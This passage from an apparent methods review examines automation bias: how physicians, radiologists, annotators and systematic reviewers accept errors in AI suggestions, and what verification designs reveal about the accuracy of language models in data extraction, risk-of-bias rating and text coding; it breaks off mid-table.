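Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the most direct test, between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, his team gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read GPT-4o's recommendations on each case.

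The researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to two equal groups. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the registry record, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

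| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows overlap more than they seem to, because the main score, for reasoning, depends largely on whether the doctor named the right disease. The best answer for the top diagnosis earned 18 points, while plausible alternatives, evidence on each side and sensible next steps earned at most one point per item. Under an earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the top diagnosis would have earned only two points.

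The averages also understate the drop in scores on the altered cases, because half of the cases came with the same advice in both groups. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the second group scored about 62% on those, 23 points lower than the first group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The doctors who read the wrong advice may therefore have scored even lower than 62%, because the others could not have been misled by it.

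Still, a score of 62% means many diagnoses were right despite the wrong advice. The result also provides little evidence about the value of the AI course, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The course didn't prevent over-reliance, but untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

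Both groups could consult a model, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of wrong advice relative to right advice, not relative to working alone. Some of the difference may come from right advice raising the first group's scores above what those doctors would have achieved unaided, and some from wrong advice lowering the second group's scores.

On the altered cases, doctors scored an estimated 85% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 75% working alone, correct advice raised scores by 10 points and wrong advice lowered them by 13. But if they would have scored 62% alone, wrong advice did no harm, and the doctors who received it only missed the benefit of correct advice. The trial can't show which is true because no doctors worked without a model.

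In other trials, the benefit of using a model varied. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later trial of a GPT-4 system built for collaboration, discussed below, found gains of 7 to 10 points. Neither result can be compared directly with the Pakistani one, because the doctors and the scoring differed.

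Some evidence suggests that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate than no advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy at baseline, then showed them predictions from an imaging system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy from baseline to 61.7%. The system was not a language model, but a research team needs the same comparison, between accuracy with and without the model, when deciding whether people should review a model's labels or code the records without it.

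### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In their reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from a human would also mislead doctors. If so, the trial may show how doctors respond to bad advice from any source.

An experiment could settle whether wrong advice from a model lowers doctors' scores because they defer more to machines than to colleagues. It would give doctors right advice, wrong advice or none, and randomly tell those who receive advice that it came from a model or from a colleague, with identical wording under both labels. If wrong advice lowered scores equally under both labels, greater deference to machines could not be the explanation.

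Sánchez reports an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which supports Zwaan's objection. However, changing the label tests only the effect of what doctors believe about the source. Models also tend to write longer and more fluent text than a busy colleague would, and testing the effect of those differences would require real notes from colleagues who had made the same mistake.

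If people defer to advice of any kind, not just advice from AI, research teams face much the same risk but may need a different remedy. A wrong label that a reviewer accepts is an error in the file whether or not she would have accepted it from a person. But warning reviewers about AI would then probably achieve little, while hiding the first answer until they have written their own should help even when the first coder is human. A model may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times because it gives an opinion on every record, whereas a colleague might give one on only a few difficult records.

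### A warning light for doubtful advice

The same researchers have since tried a different remedy, a warning beside each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint posted June 2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, all of whom could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, this time in both groups.

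One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Under the plan in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry of the same title, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the system would average the three ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

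Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and its lower end would be a very small benefit. Nobody in this follow-up received error-free advice, so it did not measure how much wrong advice lowered scores. The result therefore doesn't show that the warnings recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

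The design also doesn't show why the scores rose. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so either one might have caused most of the increase. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so the warnings may have made doctors more sceptical of the wrong recommendations, more willing to follow the right ones, or both.

A bigger problem for research use is that the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 had not made these errors itself, so it had a fair chance of disagreeing with the altered recommendations when it rated them. When an error occurs naturally, one of the three raters is the model that made it. The other two come from different companies, but models from different companies often make the same mistake, as in the audit of vaccine posts.

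Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 85%. A planted error might receive ratings of 60%, 45% and 50%, which average 52% and turn the light red. If GPT-5.1 makes a natural error that the other two models detect, the ratings might be 95%, 45% and 55%, and the light would still be red. But if all three models make the same mistake, the ratings might be 95%, 90% and 92%, and the light would be orange, as it would be for most sound recommendations.

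In the invented death report, the light would stay orange if all three models treated money trouble as mental illness. An expert used to relying on red lights might then check the record less closely than she would if there were no warning light. Such a light could still help a team find errors that only one model makes, if the experts also check a random sample of records without seeing the lights.

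### Correcting a drafted message

Reviewing a finished piece of text is closer to what most research reviewers do than diagnosing a patient with a model's help. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of review with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, in a simulation, each physician received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them.

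The researchers counted an error as missed if it was still there when the physician sent the message. This is a better measure than counting unedited drafts, because a physician can edit the greeting and leave a dangerous sentence in place. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four.

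Although the same physicians had just missed most of the errors in the drafts, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The detection rate is a rough estimate because the study used only four erroneous drafts and 20 physicians from one hospital system. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the study doesn't show whether the drafts led to more errors than the physicians would have made themselves. If a reviewer missed errors at the same rate in a file where the model had mislabelled 80 of 1,000 records, she would leave about 53 of the wrong labels in place, not counting any correct labels she wrongly changed.

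### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors do better if they answer before or after seeing a model's analysis. They planted no errors. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4.

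One group of 27 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 doctors wrote their answers first, using conventional resources, then gave them to the model with the case and could revise them after reading its response. In both groups, the model could compare its answers with the doctor's and comment on the differences. The second group's first answers also served as the baseline for doctors working without the model.

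| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, scores were 8.9 points higher among doctors who saw the model's analysis first (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

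The trial doesn't establish that reviewers should see the model's answer first. The model scored well above the unaided doctors, so a tendency to follow its answers would raise the average score even if the doctors exercised no judgement, but it would do harm on the cases the model got wrong. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model may be more persuasive when it goes first, but the trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order better protects doctors from bad advice.

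Having doctors answer first has an advantage that the average scores don't show, because it records what they thought before they saw the model's response. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The revisions clearly helped overall, but almost a fifth of those that changed the score lowered it. In the other group, nobody could count how often the model's response led a doctor to abandon a better answer.

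A research team could likewise keep both of an expert's labels. Her first label belongs in the validation sample because it is an independent review. The label she settles on after comparing her answer with the model's can go into the corrected file, since at that stage seeing the model's answer may well help her.

The trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, from doctor to model. Across 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the model went first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers when making its own analysis. The comparison was unplanned and the sample was small, but the gap is very large.

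Teams that ask a model to check a human coder's label should therefore expect it to agree too readily. The agreement would look like independent support for the label, even though the model had partly copied it. Running the model in a separate session, without the coder's label in the prompt, avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

### Showing doctors the model's reasoning

These trials mostly varied the advice or the order, so they can't show whether the written explanation itself made doctors more or less likely to accept an error. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to testing this, because doctors diagnosed blood disorders from real admission records, then answered again after seeing a language model's diagnosis, and a third time after seeing its reasoning and analysis.

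When the model's response was biased, the doctors' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The doctors tended to rate such responses as neutral or negative, so they seem to have sensed something was wrong even when they didn't reach a better answer. The estimates are extremely imprecise. One odds ratio of about 54 has a 95% interval from 7 to nearly 7,000, which supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size highly uncertain.

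Explanations also did little to help clinicians in Jabbour's imaging study. Clinicians were 63.9% accurate when they saw biased predictions with explanations and 61.7% accurate when they saw the predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both results count against assuming that a doctor who can read the reasoning will find the error in it, though neither proves that explanations are useless to doctors.

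### Experience and feedback

Hospitals and research teams often assume that a senior enough reviewer will resist bad advice. The classic evidence on this assumption comes from mammography and predates the use of language models in such trials. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez summarises, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

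| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but got most of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well. A team that compared its senior and junior reviewers only on records the model had labelled correctly would therefore see no reason to pay for the senior ones.

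Experienced readers can also miss what a system leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and contained unusually many errors. But omissions could have the same effect in research if a reviewer who would have found the eviction notice on her own doesn't look for it because the model left it out.

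In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn to distrust a bad AI system as they see its results. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. These labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

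In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how they used the drug.

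The physicians' own treatment decisions helped make the labels look right. At the rates they treated each group, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received an effective drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. On average, a physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment. The evidence against the drug came from patients who recovered without it, and their recoveries are much easier to overlook.

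Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians reported their own profession, had no medical history to consult, and hadn't been told that the system might be wrong. The disease was made up, so their medical knowledge couldn't help them, and the result is weak evidence of what a specialist would do in her own field. It is better evidence of how people learn from a stream of cases, which the physicians did no better than ordinary internet users had in the group's earlier study.

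Research reviewers usually have even less to learn from, because nobody tells them afterwards which labels were wrong. After several hundred records, a reviewer may think a model "is usually right" mainly because she often agreed with it. If she opened the source only when a label looked doubtful, she chose her evidence much as the physicians did, and she would have to count the errors in a random sample to correct her impression.

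### From diagnosis to research records

Two findings probably carry over to research review. Professional knowledge reduces over-reliance but does not remove it, as the mammography study found most clearly. Seeing an answer first can also influence an expert's judgement, whether of a mammogram or a coroner's report. Radiologists and general physicians both show this weakness, so there is little reason to expect psychiatrists or epidemiologists to be immune to it.

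The size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary use because errors were unrealistically common, as in the experiments with lay readers. They affected 50% of the cases in the Pakistani trial, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 22% in the study of patient messages. If wrong advice lowers the score by about 23 points on each affected record, as estimated for the altered diagnoses, a model that errs on 8% of records would lower the overall score by about 2 points, not 14. But reviewers may become less watchful when errors are rare, which would increase the loss from each one.

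Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in difficulty. Researchers who write an error for a trial want it to be detectable, so that missing it counts as a failure. A model's own errors need not be detectable, and the most damaging may be those that any expert in the field would also make.

Research reviewers have no patient waiting and can put a difficult record aside until the next day. But few will have anything close to the 12.5 minutes per case that the Pakistani doctors had on average. At that pace, a file of 10,000 records would take more than 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

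The task probably matters most. A doctor can't look up the right diagnosis in a vignette, but an expert can check an extracted figure or a coded label against its source. Experts could therefore catch errors in such work much more often than doctors did in these trials, provided they open the source. Judging a hypothesis about a long hospital stay is more like diagnosis, so the trials are a better guide to reviewing hypotheses than to reviewing extracted data.

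## Comparisons inside research projects: extracting data and coding text

Unlike the doctors in the trials, experts who check extracted figures or coded labels can open the source. Several research teams have tested how much this helps by comparing models with human reviewers on real projects. The results depend heavily on whether the source states the answer or the reviewer has to interpret it.

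### Six systematic reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extraction done entirely by people with a process in which Claude (version 2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded) extracted the data and a person verified it. They made the comparison within six systematic reviews that were already under way, on topics such as hospital infections, support for bereaved people and tobacco use in children. Together, the reviews provided 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

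| | People only | Claude, then a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Available data correctly extracted | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| Extracted data that were correct | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Items with a major error | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Median time per study | 125 minutes | 84 minutes |

A major error was one that could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected. The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance. The 2-point difference in accuracy is too large to be chance according to the published confidence intervals, but those intervals are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. Items that one person extracts from one paper tend to be right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is greater. The results support the claim that the assisted process was about as accurate as the human one, but probably not a much stronger claim.

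The time saved per study, a median of 41 minutes, also varied a lot between reviews. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025), a set of slides from a Cochrane training session, gives the times for each review. The median fell from 113 minutes to 45 in the review on tobacco, but rose from 60 to 85 in the one on nerve blocks for pain after heart and lung surgery. The researchers also found it hard to track time consistently.

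People got 11% of the items wrong in this task, so matching them is a modest achievement. Gartlehner also summarises earlier research on extraction without language models. Error rates were 34–36% when one person worked alone, 16–24% when a second person verified the work, and 14–16% when two people extracted the data independently. These figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable, but independent extraction appears to have been somewhat more accurate than verification.

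### How the team decided what was correct

The reference standard started as the human extraction. Adjudicators compared the human and AI-assisted versions without knowing which was which, and checked the source paper wherever they differed. If the human version was wrong, they corrected the standard. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the result "enhanced human data extraction".

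The two versions agreed on 77.2% of the items, which left about 2,130 differences to settle. Gartlehner describes checking only these differences against the papers. If both processes recorded the same wrong figure or overlooked the same result, the item would have counted as correct.

If 3% of the items on which the assisted and human processes agreed were wrong, their true error rates would be about 11.3% and 13.3%, instead of 9.0% and 11.0%. The gap would still be 2 points, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either accuracy figure.

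### Why missed data were the commonest error

The most common error was missed data, where a field was left empty although the paper contained the answer. This affected 5.5% of all items in the assisted process and 6.5% in the human one. No other kind of error affected more than 2% of items in either process, and fields that were filled in were almost always correct.

The likely reason is that "not reported", like a "no" label in the death reports, gives the verifier nothing to look up, so she has to read the whole paper and its supplements to check it. People working without a model missed slightly more, so the difficulty probably comes mainly from how papers report their data. Gartlehner also describes an earlier test of Claude on ten trials, which found six errors in 160 items, four of them missed data.

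Fabricated data were the only type of error more common in the assisted process, at 0.8% of items (about 75) compared with 0.5% (about 47) in the human process. The fabrications in the assisted process had survived a human check, although an invented figure should be easy to catch because the verifier won't find it in the paper. The human process also produced some, so the category presumably includes honest mistakes.

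### The verifiers' detection rate

The published abstract and Gartlehner's slides give the error rate only after verification, so they don't allow anyone to compute the share of Claude's errors that the verifiers caught. The calculation also needs Claude's error rate before verification. Ignoring false corrections, very different detection rates would leave the same 9% of items wrong:

| Claude's error rate before the check | Detection rate that leaves 9% wrong |
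|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 70% |

So the verifiers may have greatly improved a poor extraction or added almost nothing to a good one. Claude's error rate in the ten-trial test can't show which, because the items in the six reviews seem to have been much harder. The rate in that test was 3.7% without any verification, lower than the rate in the reviews after verification.

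Teams can solve this problem easily by saving the model's output before anyone edits it. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a plan to save Claude Sonnet 4.6's unedited output for 100 trials in children. One team will verify Claude's extraction while another extracts the data without a model.

However, the plan is to score the saved output only on items where the two teams' final versions differ. When a verifier corrects one of Claude's errors, her team will usually agree with the other team, so most of her corrections would drop out of the comparison. A detection rate based on the remaining items would be too low. Also comparing the saved output with the agreed answers would largely fix this.

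### Judging a trial's risk of bias

Systematic reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. With RoB 2, the current Cochrane tool, they rate five areas, including randomisation and missing outcome data, as low risk, some concerns or high risk. They can seldom take these ratings directly from the paper. For example, a reviewer may know exactly how many patients dropped out but still have to decide whether the missing data could have biased the result.

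In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 between March and May 2025. They compared the models' ratings with published human judgements of 200 trials, half made with RoB 1 and half with the newer tool, RoB 2. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.27–0.39 with RoB 1 and only 0.06–0.13 with RoB 2.

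With RoB 2, three of the four models flagged at least 94% of the trials that concerned the human reviewers, largely because they flagged most trials. The models also failed to retrieve the trials' public protocols, even when they had the right registration numbers. But overall agreement barely improved when the researchers used the human ratings for the area that depended on protocols. The models seem to have disagreed with the reviewers mainly because they were stricter.

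These disagreements may not all be errors. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained people typically reach a kappa of only 0.15–0.20 with each other on RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings of 50 trials with those of two groups of people. The median kappa was 0.33 with the researchers' own panel, which did not see the other ratings, and 0.14 with the original reviewers. A team that used the panel as its reference standard would therefore report a kappa more than twice as high as one that used the original reviewers.

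Simpler tools may produce more agreement. Three medical students using a new tool, ROBUST-RCT, reached a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their ratings (Vidor, de Souza and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*). But that result comes from only nine trials, and people can agree while missing the same bias.

### Right facts, different judgement

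Nyrhi and colleagues scored the models' ratings but not their reasons. The most useful evidence on the reasons comes from Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they had OpenAI's o3-mini-high assess 29 trials twice with RoB 2. The model's judgement differed from the Cochrane reviewers' in 74 of 290 cases.

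Two of the researchers then compared the model's rationale in each of these cases with the evidence the Cochrane reviewers had cited. In 19 cases, the model and the reviewers took different facts from the paper. In the other 55, the model found the same key facts but drew a different conclusion. A verifier who checked only that the rationale's facts appeared in the paper would therefore have found nothing wrong in about three quarters of the disagreements.

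Running the model again would not have exposed the problem either, because the two runs gave the same answer 89% of the time and the model scored 62.1% on randomisation both times. One of the Cochrane assessments used as the human standard also contained a typographical error. When the researchers corrected it, the model's score in one area fell because its second answer had happened to match the error.

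Models can also be too lenient. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* reports that GPT-4o often rated trials' randomisation as sound because of indirect hints, such as a well-known hospital, when the trial report did not describe how staff had concealed the allocation. A reviewer who has heard that models are too strict might accept these ratings.

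*ROBoto2* (2025) presents software for assessing risk of bias with a language model. Across 276 assessments, reviewers replaced 42.4% of the model's answers but edited only 28.7% of its rationales. If both percentages refer to the same questions, reviewers replaced the answer but left the rationale unchanged for at least 13.7% of them.

This would make sense if many rationales described the trial correctly and went wrong only in the conclusion, as Lai and colleagues found. Some reviewers may also have corrected the answer without editing the rationale. The finished file would then contain explanations that the model wrote to support answers other than the ones recorded, and a later reader would have no way of knowing. The figures show that these reviewers were willing to overrule the model, but not how often they were right.

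### Coroners' reports on child suicide

There is usually a definite answer to whether a coroner's report describes a child's suicide, even if the report doesn't state it explicitly. Osian and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to screen all 4,730 reports published in England and Wales between July 2013 and November 2023, and it identified 73 child suicides. An earlier manual review by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had found 37. The period covered by the ONS review began in 2015, so its count should be compared with the 62 cases that the model found in the same period.

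The ONS staff had chosen which reports to read from the category tags on the judiciary's website, and about 70% of reports have no such tag. GPT-4.1's main advantage was that it could screen every report in about five and a half minutes, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show that it read the reports more accurately than the staff did. The ONS did not release its list of reports, so Osian and colleagues could not check whether their 62 cases included all 37 of the ONS's.

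For the clinical check, the three psychiatrists, who were also authors on the paper, each read 146 reports: the 73 that the model had flagged and 73 decoys drawn at random from the rest. They worked independently of the model and of each other, and did not know the proportion of decoys. They initially disagreed on 27 reports. Their final labels matched the model's on 97% of the reports (kappa 0.93), which works out to five disagreements.

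The blinding and the decoys make this agreement much more informative than an ordinary sign-off. With the decoys, calling every report a child suicide would have produced only 50% agreement instead of 100%. The 27 initial disagreements show that the task was harder than the final figure suggests. Had the psychiatrists seen the model's label first, they might have accepted it in many of these cases without anyone noticing that the cases were difficult.

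The design is much weaker at finding cases that the model missed. The model had left 4,657 reports unflagged, and the psychiatrists read only 73 of them. If 20 child suicides were hidden among the unflagged reports, the sample would have had only about a 27% chance of including even one. Even if none of the 73 was a child suicide, up to 4% of the unflagged reports, or nearly 190, could be. The true number is probably far smaller, but the sample is too small to show that. The researchers could have learned more by oversampling unflagged reports that mentioned a school or children's mental health services, then weighting the results to correct for this.

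The psychiatrists also judged only whether each report concerned a child's suicide. They didn't check how the model had sorted the coroners' concerns under the 23 headings, which is the part most likely to influence policy. The ONS figures can't confirm the sorting either, because the ONS counted every mention of a concern, while Osian and colleagues counted the reports that contained it. Their claim that a national thematic review can be "fully automated" therefore goes further than their evidence, which is strong only for the reports that the model flagged.

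### Annotators who see the model's labels first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested what happens without blinding. Its 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from group conversations, mostly about Covid and vaccination in New York. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of friends and family.

A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The researchers also ran versions with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

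The suggestions did not save time. Annotators in the control group took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 seconds when the labels were already highlighted and about 78 when they appeared as text. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for some of the difference. There was little time to save, because an annotator has to read a short excerpt whether or not it comes with labels. In a systematic review, by contrast, a model can spare people much of the searching and typing.

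The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked unaided, and 81–87% when they saw the suggestions. Telling them that the labels came from AI made little difference. With labels already highlighted, all five annotators agreed on 38% of GPT-4's suggestions, up from 8% in the control group. A project that measured quality by agreement between coders would have recorded the increase as a large improvement.

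The researchers then scored the models against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the human labels differed.

Some themes changed even more. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The two sets of annotations would have led a researcher to quite different conclusions about why people got vaccinated, and a validation sample annotated with GPT-4's suggestions would pass most of the bias on to any population estimate.

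The suggestions may have made the labels better. The unaided annotators agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, and some may have overlooked themes that GPT-4 pointed out. The share of simple comprehension questions that people got wrong, about 12%, did not change significantly, so the assisted annotators had not stopped paying attention. Themes this subjective have no independent answer that could show whether the labels improved. But even if the assisted labels are better, they can't be used to measure the model's accuracy, because the model helped to produce them.

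The experiment doesn't show whether domain experts would anchor less than crowdworkers. They might, since experts probably have firmer views about what a theme means, and people who know the community may be readier to reject a suggestion. But the trials with doctors are a reason not to count on it. The reviewers in *ROBoto2* replaced many of the model's answers, but no comparison group worked without the model, so the figures can't show how much its suggestions influenced the answers they kept.

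### Coding interviews about suicide

In a Dutch study, a model's errors in coding interviews mostly went in one direction. Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, used Llama 3 70B to apply a fixed codebook to 38 interviews with people who had lost someone to suicide on the railways. Two researchers had already coded the interviews independently and reached a consensus with help from a third. In the main test, the model read a passage and decided whether a given code applied to it. The researchers had applied each code to half of the passages used to test it.

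The model's accuracy averaged 84% across the codes but varied widely between them. It made no mistakes on whether the person had travelled to the site by car, and was 92% accurate on farewell notes. Its accuracy fell to 64% for earlier communication about suicide and 62% for the person's behaviour in the last months, when guessing would have been 50% accurate.

The average also overstates the model's performance because it gives a code with 24 test passages as much weight as one with 886. Pooling all 6,874 decisions gives an accuracy of 78%. The model made 1,219 false positives and 325 false negatives, even though its instructions were to assume "False" unless the text explicitly proved otherwise. It applied the code for behaviour in the last months to 271 of the 389 passages that the researchers had not given that code.

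This problem is hard to see in Balt and colleagues' results because two columns are mislabelled. Recalculating from their counts shows that the "sensitivity" column gives the share of the model's yes answers that were right, and the "specificity" column gives the share of its no answers that were right. The true pooled sensitivity is about 91%, and the true specificity is only 65%. At those rates, the model would mark a theme as present in about 41% of passages when it is really present in 10%.

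Some of these false positives may be labels the researchers could reasonably have applied but didn't, since people coding a two-hour interview may record only the main point of a passage. But it is worrying that Llama mostly added themes, because anchoring may lead reviewers to keep them. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions mostly accepted them. A reviewer who knows that the dead man had stopped seeing friends may accept "change in behaviour" as a fair description, even if the codebook requires something more specific.

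The model's tendency to add codes could also create a false difference between groups, as in the death reports, if it codes more themes in some informants' interviews only because they talk more vaguely or at greater length.

### Tasks that suit verification

Verification matched human-only work most convincingly in the systematic reviews, where the answer was usually in the paper and a verifier could often confirm it faster than she could have found it. The human-only process was also far from perfect, which made it easier to match. Verification should also work for concrete codes, such as the means of travel, because the reviewer can point to the words that determine the code.

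Even in these tasks, reviewers should probably check blank fields differently from completed ones, because missed data made up about 60% of the errors that remained after verification in the six reviews. A team could check the completed entries against the paper and have someone search independently for everything the model marked "not reported". This would use up some of the 41 minutes saved, and no one has yet tested whether the extra search is worthwhile.

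Human reviewers agree so little on risk of bias and interpretive themes that nobody can show that verification matches human work. Checking the facts in a rationale also does not address the most common disagreement. Nyrhi and colleagues suggest using the model as a second assessor and having people resolve the differences, which is sensible as long as the human assessor reviews independently.

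## Expert judgement of machine-generated hypotheses

Reviewers who disagree about a new hypothesis, such as the proposal that late cardiology consultations prolong hospital stays, can't settle the matter from the source, because the evidence that would show whether it is true usually doesn't exist yet. If they disagree about a trial's risk of bias, they can at least reread the paper and argue about what it reports.

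### What experts rate instead

Researchers ask experts to rate how plausible, novel or useful a hypothesis is, usually on a five-point Likert scale. These qualities can conflict, because experts tend to find a hypothesis plausible when it fits what they already believe, while a truly novel one has little evidence behind it. A hypothesis's usefulness depends largely on whether it is true, which is not yet known when experts rate it.

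Researchers also have to decide how close two ratings must be to count as agreement, and some accept a difference of one point. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) used this rule to compare models' answers about the design of drug studies with those in expert protocols. It separately rated the logic of each justification from 1 to 5, so a model could score well for reasoning and still give a different answer from the experts.

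A one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale. Someone who answered 3 every time would count as agreeing with every rating except a 1 or a 5.

### Causes of long stays and readmissions

In a San Francisco hospital study, Vossler and colleagues used a model to search charts for avoidable causes of long stays and readmissions. They ran the final version in March and April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5. The model first turned each patient's notes into a timeline, then listed up to five factors that the hospital could change, each with reasons for and against, exact quotations and a suggested remedy. In a separate step, it gave each factor a confidence score from 0 to 100, which the researchers converted to a five-point score using cut-offs fixed in advance.

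Six clinical experts rated the factors for long stays from 1 to 5, and five of them did the same for readmissions. They could see the timeline, the quotations and the model's reasoning on both sides. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published counts of each score.

| | Long stays | Readmissions |
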